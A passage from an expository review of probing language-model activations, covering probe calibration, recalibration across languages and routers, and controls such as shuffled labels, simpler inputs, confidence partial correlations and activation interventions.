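The 1/12 is the variance of the random guess, so always predicting 0.50 beats random guessing by about 0.083 on every dataset. For Qwen3-8B on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the probe scores 0.157. That is better than random guessing, which scores 0.211, but worse than always predicting 0.50, which would score 0.128.

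In *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), Liu, Casper and colleagues compared probes with direct questions to the language models of the time. They had already reached a similar conclusion, that calibration explains much of the probes' advantage.

Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on easier mathematics problems and tested them on 580 answers to 145 competition problems. The results followed the same pattern for one model and the opposite pattern for another. For Qwen3-8B without further training, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for the best alternative, which used the model's token probabilities. Recalibrating the alternative with isotonic regression didn't help much on the competition problems, where its ECE was still 0.270, compared with 0.083 for the probe.

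They also trained a version of Qwen3-8B with a method that rewards it for stating well-calibrated confidence. The probe still ranked its answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865. But the recalibrated stated confidence had the lower ECE, 0.125 against 0.143. (The table gives the difference as 0.040, although these two figures differ by only 0.018.)

Kale compared probes with stated confidence in five open models of up to 32 billion parameters, using 1,800 questions per task type, with 40% reserved for testing. Before the model had answered, the best probe's ECE was lower than that of stated confidence by 0.18 for factual questions and 0.20 for logic, but by only 0.01 for mathematics. AUROC was higher by 0.05 to 0.11. The gains in AUROC are harder to attribute to labels alone, because recalibrating stated confidence with an increasing function would leave its AUROC almost unchanged.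 The gains in ECE are less informative, because Kale chose the layer with the lowest validation ECE, which favours layers where the predictions hardly vary.

### From English to other languages

Recalibration is harder when one map has to serve several kinds of input. Paganelli and colleagues trained ridge probes on 2,100 English mathematics problems and applied them to translations into nine other languages. They compared these with probes trained on 2,100 problems in the target language, and with pooled probes trained on 210 problems in each of the ten languages. The figures are averages over eight model configurations and the nine target languages:

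| Training data | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.697 | 0.095 | 0.171 |
| Ten languages pooled | 0.724 | 0.038 | 0.154 |
| Target language | 0.746 | 0.032 | 0.149 |

The English probes lost some of their ranking ability, but their ECE was three times that of probes trained in the target language. A likely cause is that the models solve fewer problems in most other languages. Qwen3-4B's success rate is 72% in English and averages 50% in the nine others. If the English probe had ignored the language, its predictions would have been about 0.21 too high on average, and its ECE at least that large. The actual ECE was 0.125, so the probe must have picked up some, but not all, of the added difficulty.

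Paganelli and colleagues then tried Platt scaling with *b* restricted to positive values, which preserves the ranking. They applied it to a related set of probes that use Qwen3-4B's activations to predict the success of all eight configurations. For each configuration, they fitted one map on labelled problems from all ten languages. When the target was Qwen3-4B itself, recalibration reduced the English probe's ECE only from 0.125 to 0.099, while pooled training gave 0.043. When the target was Qwen3.5-4B, recalibration raised the ECE from 0.133 to 0.141.

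A single recalibration map gives the same prediction for equal scores, so it can't correct errors that differ between languages. A separate map for each language could, but it would need labelled problems in each language, which a researcher could also use to train a better probe.

Recalibration can make a probe look reasonably well calibrated even when it is no more useful than a constant prediction. For gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort, the English probe had an AUROC of only 0.545. Recalibration cut its ECE from 0.123 to 0.057 and its Brier score from 0.140 to 0.126. But the model solves 85% of the problems in these nine languages, so always predicting 0.85 would also give a Brier score of 0.126. The pooled probe had a lower Brier score, 0.114, because it ranked problems better, with an AUROC of 0.693.

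Recalibration can still make a large difference when the predictions decide which model to use. Paganelli and colleagues simulated a router, a program that sends each problem to one of the eight configurations. At the setting that gave the most correct answers on validation data, these were the results on the test problems:

| Router | Problems solved (95% interval) | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| English probes | 80.8% (78.8–82.8) | 33.7% |
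| English probes, recalibrated | 85.0% (83.1–86.8) | 10.8% |
| Pooled probes | 86.6% (84.8–88.3) | 13.0% |
| Always the most expensive configuration | 85.9% | 0% |

Recalibration didn't change how any probe ranked the problems, but it raised the success rate by 4.2 points because the router compares predictions for different models. Across the whole range of settings for weighing success against cost, recalibration closed only 26% of the gap to the pooled probes (95% interval 10% to 39%). The rest of the gap comes from other differences, including the pooled probes' better ranking.

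### When the ranking itself fails

Recalibration doesn't help if the probe can no longer rank the cases. When Mishra and colleagues applied their MedQA probes to MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, AUROC fell by 0.21 on average, to between 0.52 and 0.60. On medical questions from the MMLU benchmark, AUROC fell by only 0.12.

They ruled out question format as the cause. When they rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions in the style of MedQA without changing the answers, AUROC was 0.559, compared with 0.561 before. Probes trained on MedMCQA also did poorly on MedQA, with an AUROC of only 0.607.

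By elimination, they suspect that the apparent drop on MedMCQA comes from how its wrong answers were written. One of their checks suggests that rewriting the answers may also matter. When Claude Sonnet rewrote the MedMCQA answers as well as the questions, the MedQA probe reached 0.727. Sonnet tended to make correct answers somewhat longer than wrong ones, and a classifier that only counts words has an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on its rewritten answers. Length can't be the whole explanation, because probes trained and tested on the original MedQA answers, where word counts are almost useless, still reached 0.653. But this is well below the 0.775 on the rewritten answers, so the rewriting may account for some of the original performance and some of that drop.

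### Do more complex probes help?

More complex probes have so far shown only small gains over linear ones, though they could use patterns that a linear probe misses. Mishra and colleagues replaced their logistic probe with a small neural network with 128 hidden units. This raised AUROC by 0.037 on average, and the two probes' intervals overlapped in 15 of the 16 combinations. Kale found that linear probes performed best of the types tried. Neither result shows that the relation is linear, because a more flexible probe also overfits more when there are only several hundred to about a thousand training cases.

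Simpler probes can do better on unfamiliar inputs. On clinical notes, the register furthest from the training data, a difference-of-means probe's AUROC was 0.070 higher than the logistic probe's. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the penalty on large weights makes the logistic probe depend too much on the textbook style. This seems doubtful, because a stronger penalty moves a logistic probe's direction towards the difference of means. A penalty that is too weak would explain the result at least as well.

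How a probe combines tokens seems to matter more for calibration. Sarfati and colleagues found that attention probes for Eternis-Forecaster ranked answers well but were persistently overconfident. Covariance probes, which measure how pairs of learned features vary together across the text, ranked answers just as well and were much better calibrated.

Kale changes the labels used to train the probe. "Future confidence distillation" first trains a probe on activations from after the model has answered, then trains a ridge probe to predict the first probe's output from activations before the answer. Kale reports that this recovers much of the improvement in calibration that comes from using activations after the answer. This may be because a probability such as 0.7 is a less noisy label than whether a single answer was right or wrong. However, the second probe also learns the first one's errors.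 If the first probe's predictions are 0.10 too high on average, the second one's will be too.

### What explains the different results?

Raw ECE was about 0.22 for medical probes tested on the style they were trained on, but only 0.03 to 0.05 in two of the other studies:

| Study | Training loss | Training cases | How the fit was limited | ECE on similar data | ECE after a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
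| Mishra and colleagues | Log loss | 800 | Fixed penalty | 0.22 | 0.28–0.34 |
| Sarfati and colleagues, Eternis-Forecaster | Log loss | About 47,000 | Stopping at the lowest validation loss | 0.04 | 0.06–0.14 |
| Paganelli and colleagues | Squared error | 2,100 | Penalty with the lowest validation Brier score | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Sarfati and colleagues attribute their probes' good calibration to the log loss, because the true probability minimises it. But the medical probes were trained with the same loss and were badly calibrated, and the multilingual probes were trained with squared error and were well calibrated. Training with either loss fits a probe only to its training cases, so neither loss prevents overfitting.

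Overfitting is therefore the more likely explanation. The medical probes had between 2,304 and 4,096 weights but only 800 training cases, and the strength of the penalty was fixed in advance. The other two studies had more data and used held-out cases to decide how closely to fit. This remains a conjecture because the studies also differ in their models, tasks and labels. Testing it directly would take little computation. The test would be to retrain the medical probes with a range of penalties, choose the one with the lowest log loss on held-out textbook answers, and measure how much of the raw error disappears.

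The change of register explains less of the medical result than the cut-offs suggest. ECE averaged 0.22 on textbook answers and 0.31 in the other registers, so about 70% of the error was present before any shift. For the multilingual probes, most of the error appeared after the transfer from English, when ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.10. The medical probes would probably benefit most from a better penalty, while the multilingual ones mainly need labelled data from the new languages.

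## What do good scores leave open about the network itself?

A better penalty or more labelled data can make a probe's predictions more accurate, but many researchers train probes to learn about the network, which takes more than accurate predictions. They may claim only prediction, meaning that the probe's outputs match the labels on new cases. They may claim representation, meaning that the activations carry information about the property itself and not just about something correlated with it, such as question length. Or they may claim use, meaning that the network's later computation depends on this information, so that changing it would change the output.

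Correlation, slope and calibration are calculated only from predictions and labels, so they support only claims about how well a probe predicts. If someone calculated probe A's 1,000 predictions from the length of each question, without using the network, *r* would still be 0.60 and the slope of labels on predictions would still be 1. Claims that the network represents or uses what the probe predicts therefore need separate tests.

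### Control tasks

A probe with many weights may succeed by memorising. For example, a probe for parts of speech could identify each word from its activation and look up the tag that word had in the training data. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how well a probe can do this way. Each word gets a random tag, drawn from the 45 real ones according to their frequency, and keeps it in every sentence. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising words and memorising their tags. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

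These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network probe is no better than the linear probe at predicting real tags but much better at memorising random ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, weight decay also raised a neural network probe's selectivity, from −0.7 to 6.2 points, and lowered its accuracy from 92.3% to 90.5%.

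*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind the control score that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. The paper gets labels by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier on its activations. This method scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, so it looked like the least selective method, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's own results support the paper's doubt. Their linear probe on ELMo's second layer had an accuracy of 96.6% and a selectivity of 31.4 points, so it scored about 65% on random tags. The same type of probe scored 71% on random tags using the first layer, so the difference must come from the activations. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer.

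A control task with random tags detects only word-by-word memorising. Real tags also follow rules that a probe can learn. For example, most English words ending in "-ly" are adverbs, and a probe that had learned this from traces of spelling in the activations would have high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of language models, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to show that the activations genuinely encode the property.

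### Shuffled labels and random directions

A correctness probe usually gets one activation per question, and no question appears in both the training and the test data. A control probe trained on shuffled labels therefore can't memorise anything that helps with the test questions, and it should score at chance. Selectivity then adds no information to the ordinary score. Shuffling is still a good check for mistakes, such as duplicate questions or a layer chosen on the test data, as long as the researcher repeats the whole procedure with the shuffled labels.

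Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, trained linear probes to predict which tokens a language model will predict badly. A probe's score is its rank correlation with the model's error after removing the influence of the model's confidence. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the real probe scored 0.292, while ten probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.014. This rules out chance as an explanation for the real probe's score, but not a shortcut, because shuffling also breaks the link between the shortcut and the labels.

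A better control preserves the suspected shortcut while breaking any other link between the activations and the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into a run without reasoning will produce the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles labels only among activations from the same position, so that a probe trained on them can benefit only from position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis had a higher AUROC than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For a correctness probe, the equivalent control would shuffle labels within each topic or benchmark.

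Shuffled labels can also serve as a baseline for graded labels. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, repeat the shuffling ten times and calculate

error reduction = 1 − error with real labels / average error with shuffled labels

With squared errors, this error reduction resembles R², but its baseline is a probe overfitted to shuffled labels instead of the mean label, so the two can differ greatly. With half as many weights as training cases, the error of unpenalised least squares on new data is about twice that of the best linear predictor. If the best linear predictor would explain half of the variance of the labels, the probe's error is about equal to that variance and its R² is about 0. With shuffled labels the error is about twice the variance, so the error reduction is about 0.5. The activations contain information about the label, but this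 probe's predictions are no better than a constant.

Another control replaces the trained direction with a random one. In Carmichael's table of 14 models, random directions scored between −0.06 and 0.02. Elsewhere, the paper mentions an exception for Gemma 3 1B, where a random direction scored 0.213, almost the same as the trained probe's 0.216, although the table gives −0.004 for that model. This can happen because the activations of some models vary enormously along a few directions. Those few directions dominate the projection onto almost any random direction, so if one of them is related to the label, many random directions will be too. A fair comparison therefore needs more than one random direction.

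### Simpler inputs under the same probe

Even a probe that passes these controls may be picking up something simple. A direct check is to make the same predictions from a simpler input. Lugoloobi and colleagues, for example, predicted correctness from the words in each problem.

Barenholtz did this for the places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark had studied. One simple input was the average of the static word vectors in a name. The other was a fixed vector for the Wikipedia article about the place or person, which another program had learned from the words around links to the article and from its links to other articles. The table compares them with two language models on the same test items:

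| Input to the ridge probe | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, averaged (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

A probe can reach an R² of about 0.8 without a network that processes the name. Places in the same country share a language, institutions and neighbours, and a vector that records which words occur together reflects this. Predicting the average coordinates of each place's true country would give an R² of about 0.96, higher than any of the probes achieved.

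Barenholtz concludes that the article vectors match Pythia on coordinates. Their R² is the same, but the article vectors' median error is twice as large. For Pythia to have the same R² with a much smaller typical error, it must also make some very large errors. The article vectors also had two advantages. Each belongs to one known place or person, while the language models had to identify the place or person from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the test items.

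Barenholtz tested how much the two kinds of input share by subtracting from Llama-2-7B's activations everything that a linear map could predict from the static word vectors. This removed at most a third of the activations' variance, but R² for the coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance along random directions hardly changed R².

A stricter test leaves one continent out of the training data and uses the probe to predict the coordinates of places there. The probe failed with every input, with R² below zero for both coordinates. This is weaker evidence against an accurate internal map than it may seem, because the probe has to extend a straight-line rule to a region it was never trained on, and it would also fail if the network's map were accurate but curved.

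Barenholtz's comparison tests whether the probe's success depends on what the network computes from the context, and much of the R² doesn't. Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models lack internal maps, and the results don't show that they do. A word vector that places Lyon near Paris also contains some geography, so if a probe scores equally well on two inputs, both could represent location.

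### What remains after removing output confidence

A probe for errors may be reading the network's confidence, which anyone can get more cheaply from its output probabilities. A partial correlation shows whether the probe adds anything. It is the correlation between probe and label after a regression has removed from both whatever confidence can explain. With *p* for the probe, *y* for the label and *c* for confidence,

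partial *r* = (*r*_py − *r*_pc · *r*_yc) / √[(1 − *r*_pc²)(1 − *r*_yc²)]

Probe A has a correlation of 0.6 with the success rates. If the model's confidence had a correlation of 0.7 with both the success rates and the probe, the partial correlation between the probe and the success rates, controlling for confidence, would be (0.60 − 0.49)/0.51 = 0.22. If the correlation between the probe and confidence were 0.86 instead, the partial correlation would be about zero.

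Carmichael used this method on ranks. The label was the loss on each token, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The controls were the model's confidence, meaning the probability of its most likely next token, and the length of the activation vector. For GPT-2, the probe's rank correlation with the loss was 0.549 before the controls and 0.282 after. (The paper also gives 0.514 and 0.289 for the same model, so about half remains either way.) Over 13 models, the controls removed 58% of the correlation on average. Carmichael trained the probes to predict only the part of the loss that a linear regression on the controls couldn't explain, so probes trained on the loss itself would probably overlap with confidence even more.

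Two controls can't capture everything in the output. Adding the entropy of the output probabilities reduced GPT-2's partial correlation from 0.282 to 0.196. As a stricter control, Carmichael trained a small neural network to predict the loss from the final layer, which reduced the partial correlation at the probe's best layer from 0.288 to 0.140. So the GPT-2 probe does detect information that these predictors missed. For Llama 3.1 8B, a partial correlation of only 0.093 remained after the first two controls, and none remained after the stricter one.

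Controlling for confidence tests whether the probe is redundant, which is slightly different from testing whether the network represents the property. Suppose a network estimates how hard a question is and uses that estimate to set its confidence. Controlling for confidence would then remove much of the evidence for the estimate, because the network uses that estimate. Carmichael states that the measure describes what a linear probe can extract, not what the model's own computation uses.

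### Changing the activations

To test whether the network uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the activation along the probe's direction and check whether the output changes as it should. Emneby and colleagues did this in two networks where they knew how the output should change.

The first is a small transformer that predicts sequences generated by a process with three hidden states. To predict well, it has to track the probability of each state, which can be calculated exactly. Emneby and colleagues changed the activation until the probe's reading matched a chosen set of probabilities, then compared the network's output with the correct output for that set.

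The second network is Llama-2-7B, which completes "was born in 19" after a person's name. The researchers took the activation at the end of one person's name and replaced its component along the probe's direction with the component from another person's name. If the model used that direction to complete the birth year, its answer should move to the decade when the second person was born.

They compared least squares and ridge with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until such swaps have the desired effect on the output. DAS does not predict the label, so its prediction error comes from a linear fit added afterwards.

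| Network | Method | Squared error of predictions | Squared error after intervention | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 90° |
| | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 29° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | – |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | – |

In both networks, least squares had the smallest prediction error, but changing activations along its direction had almost no effect on the output. In Llama-2-7B, the error after this intervention was 13.7, the same as without any intervention. The ridge directions worked almost as well as those from DAS. They were also much closer to the DAS directions than random directions would be, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are nearly always within a few degrees of a right angle.

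The prediction errors in the table come from the data used to fit the probes. On held-out data, the least-squares probe still had a very low error for the small transformer, 0.0004 against 0.0049 for ridge. For Llama-2-7B, its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while ridge's stayed at about 0.28. An ordinary test set would therefore have revealed the problem with the least-squares probe in Llama-2-7B, where it overfitted, but not in the small transformer.

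### Why least squares picks unused directions

A probe can predict a property perfectly along a direction that the network ignores. Suppose the property has an SD of 1 and appears in two components of the activation. The network uses the larger component, which is twice the property, plus noise with an SD of 1. It ignores the smaller one, which is exactly 0.01 times the property.

Least squares gives the loud component a weight of 0 and the quiet one a weight of 100. The probe's predictions are exact, so *r* and the slope are both 1. But an intervention can raise the prediction by 1 just by changing the quiet component by 0.01, which leaves the network's output the same. With a ridge penalty, a weight of 100 adds a large amount to the loss. If the penalty is 0.1 per training case, the weights become 0.39 for the loud component and 0.02 for the quiet one. The squared error rises from zero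 to 20% of the property's variance, but the probe now points almost entirely along the component that the network uses.

The small transformer is much like this example. A single component with practically no variance had 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. In Llama-2-7B, most of the quiet components seem to be related to birth year only by chance. For 3,976 of the 4,096 components, the covariance with birth year was within three standard errors of zero. Least squares turns such chance covariances into large weights wherever the variance is small. To check whether the quiet components might matter in combination, Emneby and colleagues ran DAS on the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights and found no direction that affected the output.

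Ridge doesn't simply favor the components with the highest variance. The highest-variance component in Llama-2-7B has a variance of 25,570, but the ridge probe makes little use of it. The variance along the ridge direction is only 3.8.

Emneby and colleagues note that they tested only one language model and that their theory covers regression on graded labels, whereas most probes are logistic. They prove that least squares is prone to this failure, but not that ridge avoids it or that networks use only high-variance directions. Their interventions only partly controlled the output. The typical error in the decade Llama-2-7B gave was 37 years without an intervention, 27 with the ridge direction and 25 with DAS.

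The ridge results depend on choosing the penalty with the best intervention effect, which requires knowing what the output should be after the intervention. This is a problem for correctness probes, because raising the activation along a direction for "will answer correctly" doesn't give the model the answer. A researcher would have to look for another effect, such as whether the model states more confidence.

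### A penalty that helps one claim and hurts another

The penalty that can compress a probe's predictions may therefore also give it a direction that the network uses. Rescaling the predictions on held-out data resolves part of this conflict, because it brings the slope to 1 without changing the ridge direction. In the small example, the slope of labels on predictions is only 1.02 after the penalty, so there is hardly any compression to correct.

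The loss of accuracy is harder to avoid, because rescaling a probe's predictions doesn't improve how they rank cases. If a quiet direction predicts the label, as in the small transformer, a probe that ignores it will rank cases less well. In Llama-2-7B, the direction DAS found was the best for intervention but explained only 31% of the variance in birth years. Prediction and intervention don't always conflict, however, since ridge was better than least squares at both on Llama-2-7B's held-out data.

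The direction Carmichael's probe uses in GPT-2 is one along which the activations vary little. Such directions can predict well without affecting the output. Carmichael didn't test the direction by intervention, so we don't know whether GPT-2 uses it.

### If the probe only has to predict

Someone who uses a probe only to predict can reply that it doesn't matter how the probe gets its predictions. For example, an operator who sends hard questions to a better model needs accurate predictions for the questions that come in. The operator saves just as much money if those predictions come from the topic, or from a direction that the network doesn't use.

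I think this reply is correct for that use, though it doesn't make every control unnecessary: simpler inputs and output confidence are also competitors.

If the length of a question or the model's own confidence predicts as well as the probe, the operator doesn't need the probe. Carmichael flagged 10% of GPT-2's tokens with the probe and 10% with the model's confidence. The errors flagged only with the probe made up 10.8% of all errors. A random ranking in place of the probe would have given 8.1%, so the probe added 2.7 percentage points over chance.

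The reply also holds only if the relation between activations and labels stays the same. A probe that relies on a shortcut can lose accuracy on new kinds of questions, as the medical probes did, and further training of the network can remove the information the probe uses. Carmichael fitted a new probe at each checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B's training. The partial correlation fell from 0.314 early on to 0.106 at the end, while the model kept getting better at predicting text. An operator who uses a probe only for its predictions therefore has to retest it on labelled cases whenever the model changes.
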